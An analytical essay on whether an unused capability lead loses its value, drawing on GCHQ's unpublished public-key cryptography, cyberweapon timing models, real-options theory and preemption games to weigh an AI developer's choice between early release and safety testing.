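# Use It or Lose It: Whether an Undeployed Frontier Capability Loses Its Strategic Value

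## What it means for an unused capability to lose its value

"Use it or lose it" is the argument that a state or company with a capability its rivals lack should use it soon, because the rivals will eventually match it or learn to defend against it, and the advantage will then be gone even if the holder never used it. People have made this argument for new weapons and for secret ways into an enemy's computers. It also comes up when a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) has a model well ahead of its competitors' and has to decide whether to release the model, restrict access to it or slow down. The strength of the argument depends largely on what "use" and "lose" mean, and each word can mean several things. The history of public-key cryptography, which British intelligence invented in secret and then did not use, helps to distinguish these meanings.

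### The invention that GCHQ kept to itself

Two people who want to exchange secret messages by ordinary encryption must first share a secret key, and until the 1970s couriers had to deliver it. Singh writes in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that American officials moved tons of keys around the world every day. In a classified 1970 paper, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, James Ellis of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals-intelligence agency, challenged the nearly universal assumption that secret communication required a shared secret key.

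Ellis's idea, as he later explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, was to let the recipient take part in the enciphering. The recipient picks a random number k, turns it into another number x by a process that nobody can feasibly reverse, and sends x openly. The sender uses x to encipher the message, and only the recipient, who kept k, can decipher it. An eavesdropper can know the whole procedure and see everything sent without being able to read the message.

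Ellis had proved that such a system could exist but had not found a practical one. Cocks (1973) described one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product N. The sender raises the message to the power N and transmits the remainder after division by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can undo this, but working them out from N is very hard if they are large enough. Two months later, his colleague Williamson (1974) proposed another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*.

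GCHQ told only its intelligence allies. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general concept at a public conference in New York. That November they published a working key exchange, almost identical to one that Williamson had written up inside GCHQ in August. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT issued what is essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA. By October 1976 an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already concluded, in a memorandum quoted in Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, that the technique was no longer a "SECRET".

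Accounts differ on why GCHQ had done nothing with it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that the agency seriously considered building the system but decided, correctly in his view, that it would cost too much. It would have needed special-purpose hardware and run very slowly, and the aim was to save money. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, was more worried about the mathematics. He thought existing technology could run the method, at roughly five minutes of minicomputer time for 1,600 bits of key, but he had no proof that it was secure and had "come to doubt the whole theory".

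Schneier is harsher in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, arguing that GCHQ's cryptographers found the mathematics but never understood its significance. That seems unfair about key distribution, since the burden of distributing keys prompted Ellis's work. It is fairer about the uses that nobody inside GCHQ had in mind. Cocks says he did not foresee where the technology would go, and Ellis's history does not describe using the method for digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. People outside saw that use quickly. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, a leading American designer of arms-control verification systems read about signatures in *Scientific American* and started work at once, and by 1986 RSA was running inside American monitoring boxes around a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

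### Exclusive value and shared value

Defining a few terms will help determine whether GCHQ had a very valuable lead and let that value decline through disuse.

A *capability* is something an actor can do reliably enough to plan around, such as reading a rival's cipher. A *lead* is the time between one actor gaining a capability and the first rival gaining an adequate equivalent. GCHQ's lead varied by capability. Ellis's concept was about six and a half years ahead of the public one, and Cocks's method was a little under three and a half years ahead. Williamson wrote down his simpler exchange only three months before Diffie and Hellman published their version, though he had thought of it well before writing it down.

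Nobody knows the length of a lead in advance, so it is more useful to speak of a *catch-up rate*, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that a rival obtains an adequate equivalent. If λ is constant, the expected lead is 1/λ. At a rate of 0.25 a year, the holder should expect a lead of four years, and should still expect four more if no rival has caught up after three. In practice, λ changes. GCHQ needed nearly four years to get from Ellis's concept to a practical method, but once the concept's public debut had shown outsiders that it was possible, RSA followed in only ten months.

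In the use-it-or-lose-it argument, *strategic value* means what a capability is worth to its holder in a world that contains rivals. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, define "strategic" differently, to help governments decide which assets deserve special attention. They call an asset strategic when it has important "rivalrous externalities", meaning roughly that it affects a country's rivalry with others in ways that firms or military organisations will not, on their own, handle well for society as a whole. These externalities matter here too, because a company that values its own lead may leave out most of what that lead is worth to its country.

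Strategic value has two parts. *Exclusive value* exists only while rivals lack the capability. *Shared value* remains after they have it too.

The obvious benefit of public-key cryptography for GCHQ was cheaper key distribution. Almost all of that value is shared, because a government that no longer needs couriers saves the same money whether or not Moscow still uses them. The exclusive value came from other people's ignorance of the method. An agency that reads foreign communications gains from every target that lacks good encryption, even if the agency never uses the method itself. Ellis remarked that most scientists realise the value of their work by publishing it, while cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried in 1979 that public-key products would be more secure than many commercial devices then on sale and so hamper the agency's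 analysts. He expected that "the technical advantage which we now enjoy will certainly be eroded".

He was right that the knowledge would spread, but it is harder to say how much the agencies lost as a result. Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's own history centre, judges that the agency went on doing its job successfully, often with help from academics. Meanwhile, the shared value of encryption grew far beyond what it offered in 1973. In *Front doors and strong locks*, Hannigan (2016), then director of GCHQ, described encryption as having changed from a tool of advantage between superpower blocs to a protection for ordinary people, and observed that almost all of life online relies on public-key encryption. Britain shares that benefit despite keeping quiet in 1973, although its silence may have delayed the benefit by a few years.

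### Withheld is not the same as unused

GCHQ kept its invention from the public and also left it idle. These are separate decisions. *Withholding* a capability means not releasing it to the public, and a holder who withholds something may still get a great deal out of it. Between the locked drawer and the printed journal there are several degrees of use:

- **Kept secret and idle.** The holder has the capability and does nothing with it, as GCHQ did with Cocks's method.
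- **Used internally.** The holder applies it to its own work and lets nobody else touch it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes AI companies doing this with models months ahead of release, and points out that a company has good reason to keep a model that speeds up research away from its competitors.
- **Given to selected users.** GCHQ shared its idea with allied agencies. AI Frontiers suggests that AI developers let cybersecurity firms find and patch weaknesses with a new model before attackers can get at it. A period in which selected defenders have a capability ahead of its wider release is a *defender-first window*.
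- **Sold.** Customers can use the capability and the holder keeps the means of producing it. Rivals can buy it as well, and study what they have bought.
- **Published.** Anyone can reproduce it. Diffie and Hellman chose this in November 1976.

Publishing a capability immediately ends the holder's lead and any exclusive value that remained. The holder keeps the shared value, plus any credit for having come first. Internal use can preserve the lead for as long as the capability stays secret. Advice to "use it" therefore means little until someone specifies the degree of use, because the same slogan can support either releasing a company's best model or using it only internally, which are nearly opposite recommendations.

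### How the value goes

Rivals may *match* the capability, as the academics did with public-key cryptography. A match destroys exclusive value and leaves shared value standing.

Rivals may find a *countermeasure* instead of matching the capability. Software exploits, which are programs that abuse a flaw in someone else's software, are the standard example. Hall and Rowe note in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that such a weapon is effective only while the flaw exists, which usually leaves a small window for using it. A countermeasure removes a capability's value more thoroughly than a match does. Once a target has repaired the flaw, the exploit is useless against that target, both to its owner and to any rival who has also found it. A countermeasure can also stop a capability from working while its owner still has the lead, before any rival has an equivalent.

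A capability can also lose its value when *something better replaces it*. In May 1970, Ellis wrote a companion paper on encrypting analogue signals. According to Hannigan, cryptography never went in that direction because communications were turning digital and the idea came to seem less relevant. Nobody had to match or defeat it. Hannigan adds that researchers may yet return to it, so even this kind of loss is not always final.

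Using a capability can hasten some of these losses more than others. An attack may lead to the patch that ends the exploit, and a public demonstration may prompt rivals to start copying the capability, but a general shift in technology will usually go ahead whatever the holder does. An assessment of any capability should therefore ask whether it would keep its value if used, as well as if left unused.

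| | Survives being left unused | Does not survive being left unused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Survives being used** | The Navajo code of the Pacific war | GCHQ's public-key method |
| **Does not survive being used** | A break into a cipher that the enemy still trusts | A software exploit |

These placings are rough. The US Marines sent messages in a code built from the Navajo language and special code words, and according to Singh, the Japanese had no hope of deciphering it. Using the code did not reduce its value, and there is little reason to think that holding it in reserve for a year would have.

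GCHQ's method would also have remained secure in use, since Ellis designed the scheme to resist an eavesdropper who knows everything except the private number. Leaving it unused did not help GCHQ keep it exclusive.

The value of a broken cipher is easier to lose. Charles Babbage broke the Vigenère cipher in the nineteenth century, and Singh thinks the British government kept his success secret so that it could read enemy messages during the Crimean War. Such a break stays useful as long as the enemy trusts the cipher. Reading the messages secretly need not disturb that trust, but acting on them too visibly can end it.

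A routine update may remove the flaw an exploit relies on before its owner uses it, and using it may reveal the flaw to the victim. But Hall and Rowe resist the idea that an exploit works only once. The victim needs time to notice the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then write and install a patch.

Writers who quantify these chances call the probability of surviving use *stealth* and the probability of surviving disuse *persistence*. The use-it-or-lose-it argument holds only in the right-hand column, where persistence is low. With a capability like the Navajo code, a holder who waits loses only what it would have gained in the meantime.

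### Two ideas that sound the same

Nuclear strategists say "use them or lose them" of weapons that an enemy attack may destroy on the ground. A commander with short-range weapons near the front may lose them within minutes of being warned of an attack, before the political leadership has answered. The American government dealt with this partly by pre-delegation, in which the president specified in advance when commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority. Fear of losing the weapons can itself push a crisis into war. By contrast, a holder whose lead expires still has a capability that works as well as before, but over months or years its rivals have acquired it too.

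*First-mover advantage* is a gain that comes from acting before others do. For example, the first shop in a new town may keep its customers after a second one opens. This doesn't require an exclusive capability, since anyone could have opened the shop. An exclusive capability doesn't guarantee a first-mover advantage either. GCHQ developed the methods years before anyone else, but they are named after the people who published them. Singh argues that by the mid-1980s the agency had nothing to lose by telling the story and could have improved its reputation with potential customers. It planned an announcement for 1987, but grew nervous when a retired intelligence officer published embarrassing memoirs, and waited another ten years.

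### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The holder can do something that its rivals cannot.
2. Rivals will soon match the capability or neutralise it, whether or not the holder uses it.
3. The capability's worth depends on rivals' lacking it.
4. Using it now secures a gain that outlasts the lead.
5. Nothing that the holder could gain by waiting is worth more.

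*Conclusion: the holder should use it now.*

Premise 2 includes the condition "whether or not the holder uses it". If rivals learn from the holder's use of the capability, the holder gains now but gives up the rest of its lead, and may be better off not using it. Premise 3 is a matter of degree, because most capabilities have some shared value, and the larger that value is, the less the holder loses when rivals catch up.

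Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. If a capability is valuable only because rivals lack it, the gains from using it should stop when they get it. The gains last only if the holder uses the lead to secure something else, such as a treaty, loyal customers, a repaired network, or the next invention. A holder who cannot do that may still get worthwhile benefits until rivals catch up, but then a month's delay loses only a month of benefits. The deadline is alarming only if the holder could secure something lasting and would lose all of it by acting too late.

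GCHQ in 1974 is a useful first test case because its lead ran out much as premise 2 would predict. Premise 1 was true on paper, though the agency had a method but no machine. Premise 3 was true of the advantage GCHQ drew from other people's weak encryption, but mostly false of the savings on couriers. Premise 4 requires that early internal use would have secured a lasting gain, and it is hard to name one. Publication would have brought credit, but it would also have given strong encryption to the people whose messages GCHQ wanted to read. As for premise 5, computing was getting cheaper, so a system that lost money in 1974 might pay for itself later. Although the secret lasted only a few years, GCHQ had no strong reason to hurry.

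## How long one holder should wait

GCHQ could hold back its method because it had little to gain by hurrying. A holder with more to gain has to weigh what it would lose by waiting against what it would gain, as in premise 5. The loss is easier to work out if rivals catch up at a steady rate whatever the holder does. A good deal of theory deals with this simplest case, a single holder facing a fixed risk, though real rivals may watch the holder and change their plans.

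### The price of a delay

Suppose that a lead ends at a constant catch-up rate λ, and that the holder discounts future gains at a rate r, so that a gain next year counts for slightly less than the same gain today. After a delay of length t, the lead is still running with probability e^(−λt), and discounting shrinks its value by a further e^(−rt). If the lead has survived, its expected remaining length is unchanged. The delay therefore costs this share of the exclusive value:

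1 − e^(−(r+λ)t)

At a discount rate near zero, a holder that waits three months loses about 39% of the exclusive value if its expected lead is six months (λ = 2 a year). If its expected lead is four years (λ = 0.25 a year), it loses about 6%.

If the holder knows that its lead will last exactly six months, a three-month delay loses half the benefits. The loss is 39% when the lead ends at a random time, because the lead might have run out after one month anyway, and the delay would then lose only one month of benefits.

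The figure of one half assumes that the benefits arrive steadily for as long as the lead lasts. The holder may instead want a single lasting prize, such as a treaty, which it can secure at any moment before rivals catch up. If the lead ends at a random time, a three-month delay still forfeits the prize 39% of the time. If the end date is known, the holder can wait three months without losing the prize, but not seven. A firm date therefore gives the holder a reason to secure the prize by then, but not necessarily to act today.

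A holder should therefore wait if the harm avoided or the knowledge gained is worth more than the exclusive value lost. For a capability with $100 million of exclusive value, a three-month delay has to be worth more than $39 million if the holder's expected lead is six months, and more than $6 million if it is four years. Shared value hardly affects the decision, because a three-month delay reduces it by about 1% at a discount rate of 5% a year.

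Each further month of waiting loses about 15% of the exclusive value if the expected lead is six months, and about 2% if it is four years. Time already spent waiting does not change these percentages. A holder that has waited three months and still has its lead should consider only whether the benefits of waiting a fourth month outweigh that month's loss. If safety tests find most of the problems they will find in the first few weeks, waiting will be worthwhile only for a while.

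Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs progress in safety against a different cost of delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he counts only effects on people who already exist. For many settings of his models, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). For a holder that already has the capability, only the brief pause is still in question.

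### When using a capability puts it at risk

We have assumed so far that using the capability does not shorten the lead. But with a double agent or a cracked code, the main danger is often that using it will expose it to the adversary. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod 1979) treats both as the problem of when to risk revealing a means of surprise and when to save it for something more important.

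He illustrates the problem with a die game in which a player can hold out for a better roll but pays to stay in. On average, accepting any roll wins $7 and holding out for a six loses $3. The best strategy is to hold out for a three or higher, which wins $8.25 on average.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt this reasoning to computer attacks. Each year the holder learns the current *stakes*, s, which are how much it would gain by using the capability now. It knows only how likely each level of stakes is next year. It can also estimate the capability's *stealth*, S, the chance that it will still work next year if used now, and its *persistence*, P, the chance that it will still work next year if not used now. The *discount factor*, w, is what a dollar next year is worth today, and Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9. The holder then chooses a *threshold*, T, the lowest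 stakes at which it will use the capability.

Writing G(T) for the average gain on the occasions when stakes reach the threshold, the value V of owning the capability is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first half covers the years in which the holder acts. It collects the gain, and keeps a capability worth V with probability S. The second half covers the years in which it holds back and keeps the capability with probability P. Solving for V gives

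V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose that a die roll sets the stakes each year, and that stealth is half of persistence. At P = 0.8 and T = 3, the stakes reach the threshold two times in three, with an average gain of 4.5. The top of the fraction is 3, the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and V is 5.77. Repeating the calculation for other thresholds and levels of persistence gives these values, which match those that Axelrod and Iliev print:

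| Lowest roll on which the holder acts | P = 0.1 | P = 0.8 | P = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **3.66** | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

A holder whose capability will probably be gone next year should act on any roll, while one whose capability lasts until used should wait for a four. The columns correspond roughly to the leads in the earlier example, because a constant catch-up rate λ implies a yearly persistence of e^(−λ). An expected lead of six months gives a persistence of 0.14, and one of four years gives 0.78.

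The reason for the pattern is easier to see from the choice in a single year. Acting brings in s and leaves a future worth wSV. Holding back leaves a future worth wPV. So the holder should act when s is greater than

w(P − S)V

which is the future value that use puts at risk. At P = 0.8 this comes to 2.08, so a three is the lowest roll worth taking. Higher persistence raises the amount at risk, and with it the threshold. Higher stealth makes the capability more valuable but narrows the gap between P and S, and on balance the threshold falls. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is a three while stealth is 0.4 or less, a two at 0.5 or 0.6, and a one from 0.7 upwards.

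If stealth equals persistence, the amount at risk is zero, so the holder should act on any roll, even if the capability would last for decades. In this model, the only reason to wait is that use may destroy the capability. A developer whose rivals would catch up just as fast whether or not it deployed would need some other reason to wait, such as avoiding harm or gaining knowledge.

The best threshold also depends on how uneven the stakes are. For criminals with stolen credit card numbers, the stakes are much the same from year to year, so they do best to use an exploit as soon as they can and for as long as they can. In international affairs, a few events matter far more than others, which Axelrod and Iliev represent with payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Using these payoffs in the formula raises the best threshold from a three to a four at P = 0.8, and from a four to a five at P = 1.0.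 At P = 0.1, the holder should still act whatever the stakes.

Impatience also loses more value when the stakes are uneven. On the ordinary die at P = 0.8, acting on every roll loses 5% of the best attainable value, and insisting on a six loses 49%. With the doubling payoffs, the losses are 19% and 23%.

The persistence of a capability saved for a crisis depends on how long the holder must wait between occasions worth acting on. At a catch-up rate of 0.25 a year, persistence is 0.78 if such an occasion comes every year and 0.08 if one comes every ten years. Axelrod, who credits the point to William R. Harris, notes that a long peace can therefore be a reason to use a means of surprise for lesser aims, such as influencing a rival's defence spending.

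### Stuxnet as a test

Stuxnet was a computer worm that infected the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev infer that it had low persistence, because it relied on four *zero-day exploits*, which abuse flaws still unknown to the software's maker. They rate its stealth as comparatively good. It sped up some centrifuges in short bursts that damaged but did not destroy them, hid the change from the control panel, and escaped detection for 17 months. They also judge the stakes to have been very high, since delaying Iran's programme was most valuable before Iran could build a weapon. All this favours using the worm as soon as possible, and they think the attackers did so. The worm probably delayed the programme by about six months.

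Stuxnet is a weak test of the model. Axelrod and Iliev assigned the parameters after the event, from what the public had learned about the worm, and their low rating for persistence conflicts with their own benchmark. They cite a finding that other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of known flaws in two web browsers over three years. If Stuxnet's four flaws had been equally hard to find, its persistence would have been about 0.95 a year, even if the worm needed all four. Stuxnet did not attack browsers, and ordinary updates might have closed its flaws sooner, so its persistence could still have been low. But the timing of the attack is not evidence of low persistence, because a holder facing the highest stakes it ever expects to see should act at any level of persistence.

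The other cases have a similar problem. Chinese military hackers kept up routine espionage when the stakes were moderate, and Axelrod and Iliev suggest that they may have expected their tools to expire soon, or expected careless targets not to notice them. In 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China cut off exports of rare earths, the metals needed for electronics and cars. At the time, it supplied 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, and the importing countries began investing in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early, because the dispute was minor and its leverage might have lasted for years.

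That seems a sensible criticism of China. But if an early attack can be explained by what the attacker may have believed, or else called a mistake, these cases do little to confirm the model. The model is more useful for working out what a holder would have to believe for "use it now" to be good advice.

### A rival model with losses in it

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that "stakes" are too vague to measure, because every situation looks important in a polarised political setting. They also think tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. Finally, they think the equation needs an explicit term for losses, such as the damage to relations with Germany after it discovered the bugging of Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev mention losses but include them in the gain.

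Paulson and Griffin replace the stakes with a gain G(t) that changes over time and add a loss L(t), which is a negative number. The value of first using a weapon at time τ is then

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + the sum over later times t of w^t × [G(t) S^(t−τ) + L(t)(1 − S^(t−τ))]

with expected values in place of future gains and losses that nobody yet knows. The holder collects G for as long as the weapon stays hidden and suffers L once the victim has found it.

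The paper proves that if gains and losses are constant, or shrink at a steady rate, the holder should use the weapon either at once or never. As written, the model makes only the opening gain depend on the weapon surviving until τ, but a weapon that no longer works cannot produce the later gains either. Correcting this doesn't change the result when gains and losses are constant, because delay then scales down their whole sum by the same factor. The holder should still use the weapon at once if the sum is positive and never if it is negative, and should wait for a limited time only if something is going to change.

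In the model, the gain moves up or down at random by a fixed step each period. For Stuxnet, P is set at 0.2, S at 0.8, the starting gain at 5 and the loss at −2. Immediate use is always best with steps of 1, but only about 35% of the time with steps of 5.

The 35% figure comes from simulating many random paths and picking the best moment on each after seeing the whole path, which no attacker can do. It therefore shows how often an attacker who moved at once would later have wished it had waited, but not that waiting was the better decision. Stuxnet's parameters were also chosen after the event.

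### Waiting in order to find out

Economists have worked out how a holder should choose between acting now and waiting when the future gain is uncertain and the holder can see only what has happened so far. They call the right to act later a *real option*, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the duty to buy a share at a set price.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The extra $86 comes from not building if the price falls, and it exists only because the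 firm cannot get its $800 back.

Now suppose that a rival may enter during that year and make the project worthless, but cannot affect a factory that is already built. Waiting is then worth less than building now if the chance of entry is above 22%, which corresponds to an expected lead of just under four years at a constant catch-up rate. With an expected lead of six months, waiting would be worth only about $52, so the firm should build at once.

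McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, work out when to invest if a project's value changes continuously and unpredictably. They begin with a canal through the Everglades. The government can still build the canal later if it waits, but it cannot restore the park after building. It should therefore wait until the benefits exceed the cost by some margin. Under ordinary assumptions about risk, they may need to be twice the cost.

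The model also allows the value to drop suddenly to zero. An innovator whose product is easy to copy faces this risk, because someone may bring out a better or cheaper version while the innovator waits. If the drop comes at rate λ, the solution is the same as before with the discount rate raised from r to r + λ, the same sum that determines how much value a delay loses in the simpler model.

For a value with no upward or downward trend, the formula is short. Let σ² be the yearly variance of the value's growth, and let b = ½ + √(¼ + 2(r + λ)/σ²). The holder should act once the benefits reach b/(b − 1) times the cost. With r at 2%, the required ratios are:

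| Risk that a rival makes the capability worthless | Moderate uncertainty (σ² = 0.02) | High uncertainty (σ² = 0.30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 | 9.39 |
| Expected lead of four years | 1.21 | 2.07 |
| Expected lead of six months | 1.07 | 1.31 |

The risk of losing a lead removes most of the reason to wait. With an expected lead of six months and moderate uncertainty, the old advice to act when benefits exceed costs is nearly right. If uncertainty is high, the holder should still wait for benefits about 30% above costs, even with a lead this short.

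These ratios probably overstate the case for speed, because they assume that rivals destroy all of the capability's value. If much of it is shared value, the holder loses less by waiting and can require a larger gain before acting. The ratios also assume that acting secures the gain, which is premise 4. The downside of acting has to include any harm that the holder cannot undo. A company that publishes an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can switch the service off, so it has less reason to delay.

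### Learning without committing

A holder can choose a middle option between acting fully and doing nothing. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) applies real-options theory to a firm deciding whether to build AI into its operations. The firm can deploy now, wait for the next generation of models, or run a pilot, which earns no operating profit but lets the firm learn how to use the next generation. If the firm deploys fully, it starts earning immediately but benefits from only part of later progress, because replacing an installed system is expensive.

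In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, a deployed system captures 20% of later improvements. A pilot is worth 0.117 in the model's arbitrary units, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying. If the system can capture 80%, the value of deploying rises to 0.358 and deploying becomes the best choice. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

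Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and he invented the numbers to show the possible outcomes. The more important problem with applying the model here is that it describes a buyer. Faster progress by others can be a reason for a buyer to wait, because there will be something better to adopt next year. For the holder of a lead, it raises the catch-up rate, so the holder loses more by waiting.

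The middle option does apply here, because a developer that delays public release can still use a model internally or give it to selected users. If this limited use earns half of the exclusive value during the delay, a three-month wait at an expected lead of six months loses about 20% of the expected exclusive value instead of 39%. The developer can also keep learning about the model's risks while it waits.

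Tewari treats competition as a fixed amount subtracted from the value of waiting. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two common shortcuts, which treat rivals' entry either as a steady loss from delay or as a random shock. Both favour investing earlier, but neither explains why a rival enters when it does. If rivals hurry because they expect the holder to act, λ is no longer a fixed risk, and the holder cannot use it to estimate the loss from waiting without first working out how rivals will respond to its plans.

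## What changes when rivals are also choosing when to act

A rival that expects the holder to act soon has a reason to hurry, and if it hurries, the holder has less time than it thought. *Preemption* means acting earlier than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will act first. It differs from preventive war, in which a declining power attacks because it fears its rival's future strength.

### Test first or rush

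Suppose two companies have built similar models at about the same time. Each can spend three months testing its model or release it immediately. If both test, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one releases immediately, it wins most of the customers and gets 7, and the other gets 1. If both release immediately, they share the customers but suffer the failures that testing would have caught, and each gets 3.

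| Payoffs to A and B | B tests | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A rushes** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Rushing is better for Company A whatever B does. A gets 7 instead of 5 if B tests, and 3 instead of 1 if B rushes. B can reason the same way, so both rush and get 3, even though each would get 5 if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the risks.

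Now suppose a company that rushes alone gets only 4, perhaps because many customers avoid an untested product. If A expects B to test, A does better by testing too. Both testing is now stable, meaning neither company gains by changing its choice alone. But both rushing is also stable, because a company that tests alone still gets 1.

Each company's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will test with probability p, testing is worth 5p + 1(1 − p) to A and rushing is worth 4p + 3(1 − p), so A should test only if p is above two thirds. If each company is 60% sure that the other will test, both will rush, and each will see the other's rush as confirming its worry.

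The payoff for rushing alone determines which game the companies are playing. Each company gets 5 if both test. With the other payoffs unchanged, if a lone rusher gets more than 5, a company gains by rushing even when it is certain that its rival will test. If a lone rusher gets less than 5, enough trust in the rival can make testing the better choice, and less trust is needed as that payoff shrinks. A company must be 67% sure that its rival will test if the lone rusher gets 4, but only 40% sure if the lone rusher gets 2. The payoff for rushing alone tends to be large when most of a capability's worth is exclusive value and the first user can turn it into a lasting gain, as premises 3 and 4 require.

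The same fear can shorten a lead. A holder that expects a four-year lead loses about 6% of its exclusive value by waiting three months, so it should run a three-month safety test worth 20% of that value. If its rival wrongly fears an early release and speeds up until the expected lead is only six months, the holder would lose 39% by waiting. It should then skip the test, so the rival's fear causes the early release.

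One side's testing can discourage the other's. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, two players can pay for information before choosing between a safe action and a risky one that favours whoever takes it first. One player's decision to learn more can make the other want to learn more or less, depending on what they believed at the start.

### How a race can use up its own prize

Economists have studied preemption mainly through firms' decisions to adopt new technology. *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) considers two firms that learn of a cost-cutting invention. The first to adopt it takes profit from the other, but adoption gets cheaper with time.

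*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) sets out the model's assumptions, and the following invented figures satisfy them. Before either firm adopts, each earns $4 million a year. If only one has adopted, it earns $10 million and the other earns $3 million. Once both have adopted, each earns $5 million. Adoption would cost $100 million today, and the cost falls at 10% a year. The firms discount future money at 10% a year.

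Adopting raises the second adopter's profit by $2 million a year, from $3 million to $5 million. Waiting saves about 20% of the current adoption cost each year, half from the falling price and half from interest. The firm should therefore wait until year 23, when adoption costs $10 million and another year's delay would save only about $2 million. The first adopter gains $6 million a year, so its ideal date is year 12, when adoption costs $30 million.

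Reinganum assumes that the firms fix their adoption dates at the outset. One then adopts in year 12 and the other in year 23. The second firm would rather have been first, but it cannot gain by adopting earlier than its rival, because the rival will adopt in year 12 regardless.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, drop this assumption and let the firms watch each other and adopt at any time. Going first now delays the rival, because adoption is irreversible and a rival that will have to share the benefits no longer finds it worth paying the cost immediately (*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, 2015). The first adopter therefore keeps the advantage to itself until year 23.

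If firm A plans to adopt in year 12, firm B does better by adopting just before that, so A wants to go earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date back to year 5, when adoption costs $60 million and going first is worth no more than going second. Before then, each firm would rather let the other go first.

| | First adoption | Second adoption | Value to first firm | Value to second firm |
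| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates fixed in advance | Year 12 | Year 23 | $44 million | $38 million |
| Free to preempt | Year 5 | Year 23 | $35 million | $35 million |
| No invention | – | – | $40 million | $40 million |

The values are profits minus the cost of adoption, in today's money. Fudenberg and Tirole call the result *rent equalization*, because the race removes all the advantage of being first. In this example, the race also leaves both firms worse off than if the invention had never existed. With fixed dates, even the firm that comes second would do better than either firm does in the race.

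A smaller prize changes the outcome, as it did in the simpler game. If a sole adopter earns $6.5 million a year instead of $10 million, the firms can still race, in which case the first adopts in year 14 and the outcome is worth $38.5 million to each. But they can also both wait until about year 30, which is worth $40.3 million to each. Neither gains by adopting earlier, because even the best-timed early adoption is worth only $40.1 million. Fudenberg and Tirole show that such late joint adoption is stable whenever the gain from preempting is small enough, and that rent equalization need not occur with more than two firms.

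The evidence that firms behave like this is thin. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of how American daily newspapers adopted offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt than newspapers elsewhere, which suggests that a rival's presence speeds up adoption. But a town that has lost a newspaper may differ in other ways, such as having less advertising. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that firms' timing depended on how many others had already adopted, or on their place in the order of adoption.

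### When nobody can see how far the others have got

The firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model know each other's position exactly, whereas developers of a secret capability usually do not. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve competing inventions in secret. Improvements come at random times and vary in size, and each firm pays for research as long as the race continues. Either firm can end the race by patenting what it has, and the firm that patents first always does better than it would have by patenting second. Each firm knows only that the other has not yet patented.

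In the equilibrium they describe, a firm patents once its invention is good enough, and that standard falls over time. The rival has probably made little progress early on, but later it may need only one more improvement before it patents, so each firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable invention.

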